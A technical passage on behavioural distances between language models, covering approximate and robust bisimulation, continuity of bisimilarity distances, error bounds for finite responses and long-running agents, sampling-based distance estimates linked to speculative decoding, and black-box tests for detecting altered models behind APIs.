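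Bian and Abate show that two states can meet this condition and still differ completely within two steps. Their counterexample also works with successive versions of a model. Suppose the reference model and its twenty successors all begin with "Well", and the probability of "Yes" as the second word rises, as before, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. If we treat all 21 versions as one system and relate the states after "Well" in neighbouring versions, a closed set must contain all 21 of these states or none of them.

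The first and last versions both move into this set of 21 states with probability 1, so the simpler definition lets us relate their starting states with $\varepsilon=0.05$, even though one always continues with "No" and the other with "Yes". This match depends on the 19 versions in between, which neither model ever visits.

The definition of ε-bisimulation avoids this because its condition must hold for every set $T$, and $R(T)$ adds only states directly related to a member of $T$. If $T$ contains just the first version's state after "Well", $R(T)$ adds only the second version's. The last version moves into $R(T)$ with probability 0, but the condition requires at least 0.95.

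Spork and colleagues note that, under the simpler definition, related states still satisfy the same *robust* formulas, whose probability thresholds every state either meets or misses by a clear margin. But "the next word is 'Yes' with probability at least 0.5" is not robust here, because one of the intermediate versions gives "Yes" a probability of exactly 0.5. The guarantee therefore does not cover this formula, even though it distinguishes the two models.

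### Requiring an equivalence

One repair is to accept only approximate relations that are also transitive. Spork and colleagues compare several of the resulting definitions:

| Definition | What related states must satisfy | Do tolerances add? | Does it give classes to merge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-bisimulation | Match within $\varepsilon$ at every step | Yes | No |
| Simpler definition | Agree within $\varepsilon$ on closed sets | Yes | No |
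| Up to $n$ steps | Match within $\varepsilon$ for a limited number of steps | Yes | No |
| Transitive ε-bisimulation | Match within $\varepsilon$, under an equivalence relation | No | Yes |
| ε-perturbed bisimulation | Become exactly bisimilar after a small change in the probabilities | No | Yes |

The last definition is the strictest. It implies transitive ε-bisimilarity, which implies ordinary ε-bisimilarity. Ordinary ε-bisimilarity implies both the simpler definition and the match up to $n$ steps. The first two implications do not hold in reverse. For every $\varepsilon$ up to 1/4, Spork and colleagues find ε-bisimilar processes that no perturbation of size 1/4 can make exactly bisimilar.

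This problem doesn't arise for two models with visible tokens. If their next-token distributions are within $\varepsilon$ in total variation everywhere, replacing both with their average makes the models identical and moves each by at most $\varepsilon/2$. Spork and colleagues measure changes by the sum of the absolute differences, which is twice the total variation, so this is a perturbation of size at most $\varepsilon$.

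If we require transitivity, though, there may be no largest relation, because a state in the middle can be grouped with the neighbour on either side but not with both. Deciding whether two processes match also becomes NP-complete, whereas an algorithm can find all ε-bisimilar pairs in polynomial time.

These definitions can also separate processes that behave identically. Suppose process $s$ moves to one of two identical states, each of which leads to "Yes" with probability 0.5. Process $t$ moves with equal probability to a state that leads to "Yes" with probability 0.4 or one that does so with probability 0.6. With a tolerance of 0.15, one of the identical states can join the 0.4 state and the other can join the 0.6 state, so $s$ and $t$ match. Merging the two identical states doesn't change how $s$ behaves, but the merged state can't join both the 0.4 and 0.6 states, so $s$ and $t$ no longer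 match.

Spork and colleagues also define versions that skip steps where the label stays the same. These suit coarse labels, such as whether a reply contains a refusal. The error in the probability of reaching an outcome then grows with the number of label changes instead of the number of tokens. But $\varepsilon$ has to cover everything that happens between two label changes, so it already includes the accumulated differences at individual tokens.

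### Merging states in a slightly changed process

Kiefer and Tang introduced the perturbed definition to simplify chains with estimated probabilities, where small errors prevent exact merging. Merging states whose undiscounted bisimilarity distance falls below a threshold may not help, because a tiny change in the probabilities can raise that distance from 0 to 1. They instead merge states that would be exactly bisimilar if the probabilities were slightly different.

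Merging two ε-bisimilar states isn't always safe, as the following example shows. State $s_1$ stays where it is with probability 1/2 and moves to $s_2$ or to an end state $x$ with probability 1/4 each. States $s_2$ and $s_3$ each stay put with probability a little over 3/4 and otherwise move to $x$. State $s_3$ is ε-bisimilar to both of the others. Merging it with $s_2$ requires changing the probabilities by only $\varepsilon$. Merging it with $s_1$ requires a change of at least $1/4+\varepsilon$, because $s_2$ remains a separate state, and $s_1$ moves there with probability 1/4 while $s_3$ never does.

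Kiefer and Tang give two algorithms that merge states over several rounds. If each round changes the probabilities by at most $\varepsilon$, the total change after $i$ rounds is at most $i\varepsilon$, so the theorem of Bian and Abate still bounds the error over $k$ steps. Finding the smallest possible merged model is NP-complete, and the algorithms aren't designed to find it.

One test used a slightly perturbed model of a communication protocol with 1,349 states. Exact merging reduced the original model to 647 states but the perturbed one only to 961. A better algorithm recovered all 647 with a tolerance of 0.001 or 0.01. With a tolerance of 0.1, it merged states that behaved differently, leaving only 196. The order in which the algorithm examines states also affects the result. In a four-state example, one order merged three of the states and another merged none.

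This approach gives a developer a smaller process with a known error, but no unique answer to whether two states are the same.

### Stopping after a fixed number of exchanges

*Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) proposes comparing AI "personality clones", systems that imitate a particular person, by how long a conversation it takes to tell them apart. Two systems are equivalent up to $k$ exchanges if no conversation of at most $k$ exchanges distinguishes them, so a larger $k$ sets a stricter requirement.

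Exact matching over the first $k$ exchanges is an equivalence relation for every $k$, but only because it allows no difference within those exchanges. It ignores later exchanges, so a model whose behaviour first differs from the reference model's on the eleventh exchange still counts as matching when $k = 10$.

Brunet also proposes a graded score, equal to 1 minus a judge's advantage over guessing. If the judge is right with probability $a$, the advantage is $|2a-1|$. In the guessing game of Bian and Abate, the best judge's advantage equals the total variation distance. Calling two systems "the same" when this advantage is below 0.05 still doesn't give an equivalence relation, because twenty changes that are each below the threshold can add up to an obvious one. Brunet presents the link to bisimulation as an analogy and leaves a quantitative version based on behavioural distances to future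 work.

A developer can also limit the number of steps and allow a small error at each. A tolerance of 0.001 per token guarantees a total variation of at most 0.05 over the first 50 tokens. This slows the growth of the error but doesn't make the relation transitive.

### Dividing the distributions into cells

Researchers who extract automata from language models have found a way to keep transitivity. They look for a *probabilistic deterministic finite automaton*, a machine with finitely many states. Each state has its own next-token distribution, and the token written determines the next state. An earlier algorithm by Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav used a threshold to group prefixes, so its groups were not unique.

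Carrasco and colleagues show that grouping prefixes by a threshold can also miss a small automaton that approximates the model well. One example is a model that can only write the letter "a" or stop. It continues with probability 0.4 at certain lengths and 0.6 at all others, and the gaps between those certain lengths keep growing. A one-state automaton that always continues with probability 0.5 is within 0.1 of this model at every length. Yet no finite grouping of the model's prefixes keeps those in the same group within a threshold of 0.15, because infinitely many prefixes differ from one another by 0.2 after some shared continuation.

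Mayr and Yovine (2022), in *Towards Efficient Active Learning of PDFA*, replace the threshold with fixed intervals. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into $\kappa$ equal intervals and treat two distributions as equal if, for every token, the two probabilities fall in the same interval. Two prefixes are equivalent if their next-token distributions are equal in this sense after every possible continuation. This relation is transitive, and appending the same token to two equivalent prefixes keeps them equivalent, so there is exactly one way to merge equivalent prefixes.

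Dividing the range of probabilities into $\kappa$ equal intervals can separate values that are almost the same. With ten intervals, 0.199 and 0.201 fall in different intervals, while 0.200 and 0.299 share one. If two distributions place each token's probability in the same interval, no token's probability differs by more than $1/\kappa$, but with a large vocabulary the total variation between them can still be large. Suppose one model spreads its probability evenly over 100 tokens and another spreads it evenly over 100 different tokens. Every probability is 0 or 0.01, so all of them fall in the first of the ten intervals, and the distributions count as equal although their total variation is 1.

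Other partitions keep only what a particular use requires. One groups distributions by their most likely token. That is enough for a system that always picks that token, but it doesn't distinguish a top token with 51% probability from one with 99%. *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (Mayr and Yovine, 2024) deals with models whose output is restricted so that some tokens have probability zero. According to Carrasco and colleagues, that work also required equivalent distributions to allow the same tokens, so a rare token never counts as forbidden.

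The choice of partition strongly affects the size of the extracted automaton. *A Congruence-based Approach to Active Automata Learning from Neural Language Models* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2023) extracted automata from a small neural network trained on short DNA sequences. The automaton had 811 states when the partition used ten probability intervals, 299 when it used only the ranking of the symbols, and 79 when it used only the most likely symbol.

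Mayr and colleagues also compared two Transformers trained on malicious web requests, one with 27,000 parameters and the other with 6.5 million. Both predicted the next character with more than 97% accuracy. Within a minute, the algorithm found that they were not equivalent even when compared only by their most likely next character, because their most likely first characters differed. Comparing models with a partition gives consistent results, but a single difference is enough to make two models non-equivalent, and the result doesn't show how far apart they are.

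## When a small change in probabilities breaks zero distance

Exact bisimilarity is transitive and needs no threshold, so it avoids the problems of approximate matching. But it is of little practical use if a tiny change to one of two identical models can move them far apart. In some processes, an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities raises the undiscounted bisimilarity distance $\delta$ from 0 to 1.

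### A fair coin and a slightly biased one

Suppose one person tosses a fair coin forever, another tosses a coin that lands tails with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$, and an observer sees every result. Fatmi and colleagues (2025) use this example to show that the distance between the two processes is 0 when $\varepsilon=0$ but jumps to 1 for any positive $\varepsilon$.

*Continuity Properties of Distances for Markov Processes*, an earlier paper by Jaeger, Mao and colleagues, gives a similar example with a short proof. The results of two tosses differ with probability at least $\varepsilon$, however we couple them. The coupled runs therefore agree on all of the first $k$ tosses with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, which goes to zero as $k$ grows. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, this bound is 0.37 after 1,000 tosses and 0.00005 after 10,000.

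The earlier example in which two people toss their coins only until they land tails behaves very differently. There the distance is

$$\delta=\frac{\varepsilon}{\tfrac12+\varepsilon}\le 2\varepsilon,$$

so a small bias causes a small distance. About half the time, the next toss ends both runs together, and the coins have few chances to separate.

Jaeger and colleagues show that the total variation distance between the two infinite sequences of results also jumps to its maximum, so the restriction to step-by-step couplings doesn't cause the jump. The distance is maximal because the long-run share of tails is $\tfrac12$ for one coin and $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ for the other, so someone who watches forever can always tell them apart. But this can take a very long time. If the observer scores 1 for tails and −1 for heads, and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the expected scores take 250,000 tosses to move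 one standard deviation (500) apart.

A small change in the probabilities can raise the distance sharply, but a small enough one can't lower it sharply. This is because $\delta$ is the limit of the distances after $n$ rounds, which increase with $n$ and depend smoothly on the probabilities. If two states are 0.3 apart, their distance after some finite number of rounds is already almost 0.3. A small enough change barely alters that distance, so $\delta$ can't fall far below 0.3. Fatmi and colleagues prove this property, known as *lower semi-continuity*, for every pair of states.

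### Robust bisimilarity

Fatmi and colleagues separate the two kinds of coin example by whether coupled runs ever reach the same state. A *coupling rule* assigns a coupling of the next steps to every pair of states. Two states are *robustly bisimilar* if some coupling rule brings their runs to the same state with probability 1.

Two runs in the same state can stay together forever, even if that state's probabilities change, because the change applies to both runs. Two runs in different states that behave alike may stop doing so, because a change can affect one state and not the other.

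If two people each toss a fair coin until it lands tails, both runs end in a shared "tails" state, so the two coins are robustly bisimilar. If they toss forever, each coin has its own "heads" and "tails" states and the runs never reach a shared state, so the two processes are bisimilar but not robustly bisimilar.

Robust bisimilarity is an equivalence relation and a bisimulation, so we can use it to merge states in the usual way, although it may merge fewer of them than ordinary bisimilarity does. It allows for small errors and, unlike ε-bisimulation, is transitive. Also unlike ε-bisimulation, it requires states to behave exactly alike under the current probabilities, and it adds a condition on what happens if those probabilities change.

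### When the distance is continuous

The distance between $s$ and $t$ is *continuous* at given transition probabilities if it approaches its value there whenever other transition probabilities approach the given ones. Fatmi and colleagues assume that the process has finitely many states. They allow any state's probabilities to change, and a change may add a transition that was previously impossible.

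In 2025 they proved that the distance is continuous for every robustly bisimilar pair, and conjectured that it is discontinuous for all other bisimilar pairs. In 2026, Fatmi and colleagues proved the conjecture and extended the result to pairs that aren't bisimilar. Let $\rho(s,t)$ be the highest probability with which any coupling rule brings the runs from $s$ and $t$ to the same state. Then

$$\rho(s,t)\le 1-\delta(s,t),$$

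and the distance is continuous exactly when the two sides are equal. For bisimilar states, $\delta=0$, so the condition becomes $\rho=1$, which is robust bisimilarity.

The inequality holds because runs that have met can stay together. If two runs meet with probability $\rho$, the probability that they ever show different labels is at most $1-\rho$, and $\delta$ is the lowest value of that probability that any coupling rule achieves.

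Under the best rule, two coupled runs may meet, show different labels, or continue forever through pairs of different but bisimilar states. Runs of the third kind add nothing to the distance at first, but the distance can jump because a tiny change in the probabilities can make them show different labels. In one of the paper's examples, two states are at distance 1/4 and their runs can meet with probability at most 1/4. With the remaining probability of 1/2, the runs continue forever without meeting or showing different labels, and a small change raises the distance to 3/4. In the same process, another pair is at distance 1/2 and its runs meet with probability 1/2. This leaves no probability for runs of the third kind, so the distance is continuous for that pair.

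**Why the condition is sufficient.** Suppose some coupling rule makes the runs meet with probability $1-\delta$. For any small $x>0$, they meet within some finite number of steps $k$ with probability at least $1-\delta-x$. If the transition probabilities change slightly, a slightly different coupling rule fits the new process. Each path of at most $k$ steps keeps nearly its old probability, so the runs still meet with probability close to $1-\delta$. The new distance is therefore at most slightly above $\delta$. Lower semi-continuity prevents it from being far below $\delta$, so it is close to the old distance.

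**Why it is necessary.** Suppose no coupling rule makes the runs meet with probability $1-\delta$. Some runs must then continue forever through pairs of different, bisimilar states. Fatmi and colleagues construct a change that separates all such pairs. They number the states, and in state $i$ they move probability $i\varepsilon$ from a next state with one label to a next state with another. Two bisimilar states originally had the same probability of showing each label next. Because the two states have different numbers, these probabilities now differ by at least $\varepsilon$, so any coupling produces different labels with probability at least $\varepsilon$ at every step.

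As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the runs take longer to separate, but the probability that they eventually separate may not shrink. Suppose two states with the same label originally never move. After the change, at each step, one moves with probability $3\varepsilon$ and the other with probability $4\varepsilon$ to a shared state with a different label. The best coupling moves both together with probability $3\varepsilon$ and only one of them with probability $\varepsilon$, so the distance is $\varepsilon/4\varepsilon=1/4$, however small $\varepsilon$ is. In the example that illustrates the proof, half the coupled runs reach such a pair, and the distance between the starting states rises from 1/4 to 3/8. The rest of the proof shows that no other couplings can avoid the jump.

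Fatmi and colleagues leave bounding the size of the jump to future work, but the argument for sufficiency gives a simple bound. After a small enough change, the runs can still meet with probability close to $\rho$, so the new distance is at most about $1-\rho$. The example where the distance rises from 1/4 to 3/4 reaches this bound exactly.

These jumps matter even when the original distance isn't zero. In the earlier example with orange states, we could use one state's result for another because the two were only 0.05 apart. A third state in that process is also 0.05 from the first, but any small positive change of a certain kind raises that distance to 1. If the probabilities are only estimates, this substitution is safe for the first pair but not for the second.

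### How often the distance can jump

An algorithm can find every pair of states with a discontinuous distance. It starts with the pairs that are bisimilar but not robustly bisimilar. It then repeatedly adds any pair for which every optimal coupling gives some probability to a pair already on the list, until no more qualify. The running time is polynomial in the number of states.

Fatmi and colleagues implemented their methods in PRISM, a program for checking properties of probabilistic models. In the 2025 experiments, they computed robust bisimilarity for standard benchmark models and randomised algorithms. The computation took less than a minute for 152 of the 170 models and ran out of memory for 10. For nine of the 13 families of models in their summary, robust and ordinary bisimilarity merged the same states.

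For other models the difference was large. Ordinary bisimilarity reduced one version of a file-transfer protocol from 1,349 states to 10, but robust bisimilarity reduced it only to 711. A model of Crowds, a protocol for anonymous web browsing, shrank from 111,294 states to 81 under ordinary bisimilarity and to 38,770 under robust bisimilarity, which took 49 minutes to compute. About half of the merging in the file-transfer model, and about a third in the Crowds model, therefore relied on probabilities being exactly right.

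The 2026 experiments checked continuity for all pairs of states, including those that aren't bisimilar. This requires computing all the distances first, which limited the models to fewer than 200 states. The table gives some of Fatmi and colleagues' results for models with at least one discontinuous distance.

| Model | States | Time to compute distances | Time to check continuity | Pairs with a continuous distance |
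|---|---|---|---|---|
| File transfer, first set of labels | 89 | 17.3 s | 16.2 s | 34.6% |
| File transfer, first set of labels | 143 | 156.3 s | 252.9 s | 22.9% |
| File transfer, second set of labels | 173 | 21.5 s | 18.2 s | 8.3% |
| Crowds | 77 | 126.9 s | 8.5 s | 16.7% |
| Oscillators | 57 | 5.1 s | 0.002 s | 94.6% |

The percentages include pairs at distance 1, which are always continuous because their distance can't rise. Continuous pairs with a distance below 1 made up only 1.6% to 6.5% of all pairs in the file-transfer and Crowds models, compared with 82.2% in the oscillator models. These models all have some discontinuous distances, but in the other models the researchers checked, every distance was continuous.

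The test also counts changes that may be impossible in a real system, such as a new transition out of a state that marks the end of a program. Fatmi and colleagues plan to study changes that neither add nor remove transitions. This restriction would rule out some jumps, but not the one in the two-coin example, because heads and tails are both possible before and after the change.

### What discounting gives up

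The discounted distance $\delta_\gamma$ never jumps. A difference that first appears after step $k$ adds at most $\gamma^k$ to it, so only a finite number of steps matter for any required accuracy, and the probabilities over those steps change smoothly. For the two coins that are tossed forever, the discounted distance satisfies

$$\delta_\gamma=\gamma\big(\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\,\delta_\gamma\big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta_\gamma=\frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma+\gamma\varepsilon}.$$

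| Bias $\varepsilon$ | No discount | $\gamma=0.999$ | $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.909 | 0.497 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.090 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.091 | 0.010 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The distance approaches zero as the bias does if the discount factor is fixed, but for a fixed positive bias it approaches 1 as the discount factor approaches 1.

The discounted distance gives so little weight to late differences that it guarantees nothing about properties without a time limit. Jaeger and colleagues show that a small enough discounted distance does guarantee similar probabilities for a property with a fixed time limit, but how small it must be depends on the limit.

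Jaeger and colleagues also prove that no distance can both be continuous in the transition probabilities and give a single guarantee that covers all properties with a time limit, however long the limit is. In the coin example, for any bias, there is a number of tosses after which the share of tails is almost certainly close to 1/2 for the fair coin and almost certainly not for the biased one. A distance that guarantees similar probabilities for every such event therefore can't be small for any positive bias. The jump in $\delta$ follows from its guarantee, so a different construction that kept the guarantee wouldn't remove it.

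A distance can be continuous if it gives weaker guarantees. Jaeger and colleagues draw properties at random and take the expected difference between two models' probabilities of satisfying them. This average changes continuously and limits the difference for each property, but the limit is looser for rarely drawn properties. For example, if a developer gives equal weight to 1,000 tests, an average difference of 0.00001 allows a difference of up to 0.01 on any one test.

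Banse, Abate and Jungers (2025) show that a newer alternative, the *Cantor–Kantorovich distance*, is a discounted sum of the total variation distances between traces of each finite length. Jaeger and colleagues had already proved that discounted sums of this kind are continuous but give no guarantee about properties without a time limit.

### Responses that end

These papers don't discuss language models, but we can apply their results to the side-by-side construction with visible tokens. Suppose two identical models, $p$ and $q$, have a cap on response length and move to one shared end state when a response ends. Each prefix has one copy per model, so the two runs are in different states while the models are writing. If the coupling makes them write the same tokens, they reach the end state together with probability 1. Identical models are therefore robustly bisimilar, and a small enough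 change to one of them causes only a small distance.

The theorems apply because the number of prefixes is finite. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a length cap of 500 tokens, there are about $10^{2500}$ prefixes, far too many for the algorithm in PRISM. For visible tokens, however, we can also work out directly how small the distance is.

Suppose the change moves the next-token distribution by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation at every prefix. Choose any number of tokens $k$. The coupled runs disagree within the first $k$ tokens with probability at most $k\varepsilon$. If they haven't disagreed by then, they can do so later only if the response is longer than $k$ tokens. Therefore

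$$\delta\le k\varepsilon+\Pr\nolimits_q(\text{more than } k \text{ tokens}).$$

If $k$ is the cap $N$, the second term is zero and the bound is $N\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.00001$ and a cap of 500 tokens, the distance is at most 0.005. For a reasoning model with a cap of 50,000 tokens, the same $\varepsilon$ gives a bound of 0.5. If every response has that length and the models differ by exactly $\varepsilon$ at each token, the distance is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^{50{,}000}\approx 0.39$. The distance is continuous in the token probabilities for any cap, but it can rise up to $N$ times as fast as they change.

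If long responses are rare, a smaller $k$ gives a better bound. If 99.9% of responses end within 1,000 tokens, the distance is at most $0.01+0.001=0.011$, even if the cap is 50,000 tokens.

Whether the distance is continuous under the theorems depends on how we represent the end of a response. If each model has its own end state, the two runs never reach the same state. Identical models are then still at distance zero, but they are not robustly bisimilar, so the distance is formally discontinuous. It jumps when one end state gets a tiny probability of moving to a state with another label, as if a finished response could start again. Fine-tuning can't cause this, because the software stops generating text after the end-of-sequence token. A shared end state builds in the restriction that only token probabilities can change. Under that restriction, the bound above also holds with separate end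 states.

### Agents that keep running

An agent that monitors a server or answers a mailbox may never produce a final token. Two identical agents of this kind are at distance zero, but their runs never reach a shared end state. As with the two coins, a small change in probabilities can raise the distance to 1. If fine-tuning changes the next-token distribution by at least $\varepsilon > 0$ in total variation at every prefix, the original and fine-tuned agents' runs agree for $k$ tokens with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k$. This bound tends to zero as $k$ grows, so the distance is 1.

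For example, suppose an agent takes one action per second, every action is visible, and fine-tuning changes each distribution over actions by one in a million. If we compare the agents over a fixed period, the distance depends heavily on its length:

| Period | Actions | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 3,600 | 0.004 |
| One day | 86,400 | 0.083 |
| 30 days | 2,592,000 | 0.925 |
| No limit | Infinite | 1 |

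Some changes to an unending agent keep the distance small. If fine-tuning affects only the first 1,000 actions, the distance is at most 0.001, however long the agent runs afterwards. More generally, the distance is at most the sum of the largest possible differences at each step, so it stays small if these differences shrink quickly enough.

If the state is the agent's full transcript, an agent that runs forever has infinitely many states, so the theorems of Fatmi and colleagues don't cover it. The argument with $(1-\varepsilon)^k$ still works, because it doesn't depend on the number of states. If the agent can read only its most recent 100,000 tokens, we can use those tokens as the state. This makes the number of states finite, and the theorems then show that the distance between two identical agents is discontinuous.

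Many agents usually finish but occasionally get stuck. Suppose 99% of an agent's runs end within 1,000 tokens and the other 1% continue forever. With $\varepsilon=0.000001$, the bound for responses gives a distance of at most $0.001+0.01=0.011$. As the change gets smaller, the bound falls towards 0.01, the share of runs that never end.

Coarser labels remove harmless differences in wording but not the sensitivity to rare events. Suppose the label records only whether an agent has deleted a database yet, and both agents enter a shared end state when they do so. The reference agent deletes it with probability $a$ at each step and the fine-tuned agent with a higher probability $b$. The best coupling makes both delete it at the same step whenever possible, which gives

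$$\delta=1-\frac{a}{b}.$$

If $a$ is zero, the distance is 1 for any positive $b$. If $a$ is one in a billion and $b$ is two in a billion, the distance is 1/2. Two agents that both have the lower rate are robustly bisimilar, because both eventually reach the shared end state, so the distance between them is continuous. Yet raising one agent's rate by one in a billion increases the distance from 0 to 1/2. Continuity guarantees only that a small enough change keeps the distance near 0, and for an event this rare, the change would have to be far smaller than one in a billion.

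## Estimating the distance between two real models

There are too many prefixes to compute the distance between two real models exactly, but anyone who can read the models' token probabilities can estimate it from a sample of responses. Text alone is enough to test whether the models differ, but not to determine how close they are.

### The cost of an exact answer

In each round, the usual algorithm solves one transport problem for every action and every pair of states. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, a round takes on the order of $|A||S|^4\log|S|$ operations, according to Ferns and colleagues, so doubling the number of states multiplies the work by more than 16.

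In tests from 2006 with a discount factor of 0.9, Ferns and colleagues took 41 seconds to compute the exact metric for a process with 36 states and 17 minutes for one with 64. The exact computation failed on grids with 100 and 196 states. Another version needed less computation. It sampled ten next states for each state and action, then compared two states by pairing their samples so that the total distance was as small as possible. This version finished the 196-state grid in 40 minutes, and merging states with it worked almost as well as with the exact metric, but it still stores a distance for every pair of states.

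The token-level formula avoids the transport problems, but it still requires one distance per prefix. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, storing a four-byte number for every three-token prefix would take four petabytes.

### Averaging over sampled responses

We can avoid listing the prefixes by rewriting the formula as an average. As before, $p$ is the fine-tuned model, $q$ is the reference model, and $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the probabilities they give to token $t$ of a response $y$. Dividing each factor by $q_t$ and multiplying the whole product by $q(y\mid x)$ gives

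$$1-\delta(x)=\sum_y\prod_t\min(p_t,q_t)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\Big[\prod_t\min\Big(1,\frac{p_t}{q_t}\Big)\Big].$$

To estimate $\delta(x)$, we draw responses from the reference model, compute this product for each one, and subtract the average from 1. The estimate is unbiased for any number of responses. The probabilities must be the ones the models sample from, after applying any temperature setting or rule that cuts off unlikely tokens. Scoring a finished response is faster than generating it, because a model can process all its tokens in parallel. *DiFR* (2025), which proposes ways to verify a provider's outputs, puts the speed-up at three to five times.

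The same responses also give an estimate of total variation. The only change is to take the minimum after multiplying:

$$1-TV(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\Big[\min\Big(1,\prod_t\frac{p_t}{q_t}\Big)\Big].$$

For the earlier example with tokens A, B, C and D, the two averages are 0.80 and 0.81, as they should be:

| Response | Probability under $q$ | Minimum at each token | Minimum for the whole response |
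|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 0.35 | 1 | 1 |
| A, D | 0.15 | 0.1/0.3 = 0.333 | 0.06/0.15 = 0.4 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Weighted average | | 0.80 | 0.81 |

When labels are coarser than tokens, the first estimate gives only an upper bound on $\delta$, and researchers turn to learned distances instead.

### The link with speculative decoding

The product has a direct meaning in *speculative decoding*, which speeds up text generation by having a small draft model propose several tokens and a larger model check them all at once. Sharma (2026) explains in *TVP* that the larger model accepts each token with probability $\min(1,p_t/q_t)$, where $p$ is the larger model and $q$ is the draft model. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens to which $p$ gives more probability than $q$. The final text then has exactly the larger model's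 distribution.

If the reference model drafts a whole response and the fine-tuned model checks it, the product is the probability that the fine-tuned model accepts every token, and $\delta$ is the probability that it rejects at least one. This holds because the acceptance rule is a maximal coupling of the two next-token distributions, so the drafted token and the final one agree with probability 1 minus the total variation distance between those distributions.

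Counting the rejections gives a different number. *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (2024) proves that the expected number of rejections equals the expected sum of the token-level total variations. This sum is the upper bound on $\delta$ used earlier for KL divergence, and it can exceed 1 because decoding continues after each rejection. In the paper's simulation, the average number of rejections over 5,000 runs converged to the predicted 16.41.

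For long responses, the average length of agreement is often more informative than $\delta$. Sharma gives a formula for this length, the expected number of tokens accepted before the first rejection, and we can estimate it by adding the partial products along each response. Over 500 tokens, $\delta$ is above 0.99 whether the models differ by 0.01 or by 0.05 at every token, but the coupled runs agree for about 98 tokens on average in the first case and 19 in the second.

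### How many responses it takes

Each product lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. With $n$ independent responses, the probability that the estimate is wrong by $\eta$ or more is at most $2e^{-2n\eta^2}$. For an error below 0.01 with 95% confidence, we need

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\times 0.01^2}\approx 18{,}400.$$

The number of responses needed doesn't depend on their length, the vocabulary or the size of the models. At 500 tokens per response, it comes to about 9 million tokens.

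The same number of responses is enough to estimate an average over prompts if we draw a new prompt for each response, although such a sample can easily miss a rare prompt. Estimating the distance separately for each of 1,000 prompts takes many more responses. For 95% confidence that all 1,000 estimates are within 0.01 of the true values, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size of about 53,000 responses per prompt.

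The inequality is loose when the distance $\delta$ is small, because the variance of each product is at most $\delta(1-\delta)$. If $\delta=0.001$, the standard error with 18,400 responses is at most 0.00023.

We can also draw the responses from the fine-tuned model and use $\min(1,q_t/p_t)$. The average is the same, but the noise can differ. Suppose fine-tuning adds a new opening word that the reference model never uses, with probability 0.01, and scales down the probability of every other response by the same factor. Every response drawn from the reference model then gives a product of exactly 0.99, so one response is enough to find the distance. Responses drawn from the fine-tuned model give 0 in 1% of cases and 1 in the rest, so it takes thousands to measure the distance well. If fine-tuning removes a behaviour instead, drawing from the fine-tuned model is better.

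### Testing with text alone

Customers and outside auditors usually can't read the token probabilities of a model that a company serves over the internet, but they can still test whether two served models give the same distribution of responses. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) designed such a test in *Model Equality Testing* to detect providers that secretly alter a model. With 25 prompts and responses of up to 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256, there are about $10^{257}$ possible pairs of prompt and response. The same response may never appear twice, so the tester learns very little from counting exact matches.

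Their test measures resemblance instead. Let $k(y,y')$ be the number of positions at which two responses have the same token. For two models $P$ and $Q$, the test estimates

$$\mathbb{E}_{P,P}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}_{Q,Q}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{P,Q}[k(y,y')],$$

a form of *maximum mean discrepancy*. It is zero if the models are the same, and positive if responses resemble others from the same model more than they resemble responses from the other model. To set the threshold, the researchers simulated 1,000 comparisons of the reference model with itself and allowed 5% false alarms.

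With an average of ten responses per prompt from each model, the test's median *power*, or probability of detecting a real change, was 77.4%. The changes included watermarks and storing the weights with fewer bits. Power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. In 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services.

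Later tests need fewer queries or more information:

- *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs only one response per prompt from the tested service. It ranks that response among many that the auditor generates with the reference model. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely.
- Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and compare the log-probabilities of the first token of the reply. Only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log-probabilities.
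- Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two first tokens are almost tied. At temperature 0, where a model picks its most likely token, a tiny change in the weights can break the tie.
- *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. It scores how surprising each response is under the advertised model, adjusts for the provider's temperature, and counts the responses that are still very surprising.

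Two of these tests report an *AUC*, the probability that a changed model scores as more different than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Test | Queries to the tested service | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 250 | 77.4% median power |
| Log-probability tracking | 10, one token each | AUC 0.915 |
| Near-tied first tokens | 15, one token each | AUC 0.9 |
| *API-TAIL* | 200 | Power of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings, with 10% of requests diverted |

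The results come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the tests. In the log-probability study, however, log-probability tracking scored an AUC of 0.915 and Model Equality Testing scored 0.670 on the same 290 altered models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) likewise found that log-probabilities give stronger guarantees than text alone.

The task is harder because honest providers choose their own temperatures, repetition penalties and default instructions, all of which change the text. *API-TAIL* set its thresholds so as not to flag any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, and its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. Adapted versions of Model Equality Testing and the rank test, calibrated on the same configurations, detected none of the cases in which 10% of requests were diverted to a substitute model. *API-TAIL* also performed poorly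 in one setting where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, with a power of 0 when 10% of requests were diverted and 0.07 when 25% were.

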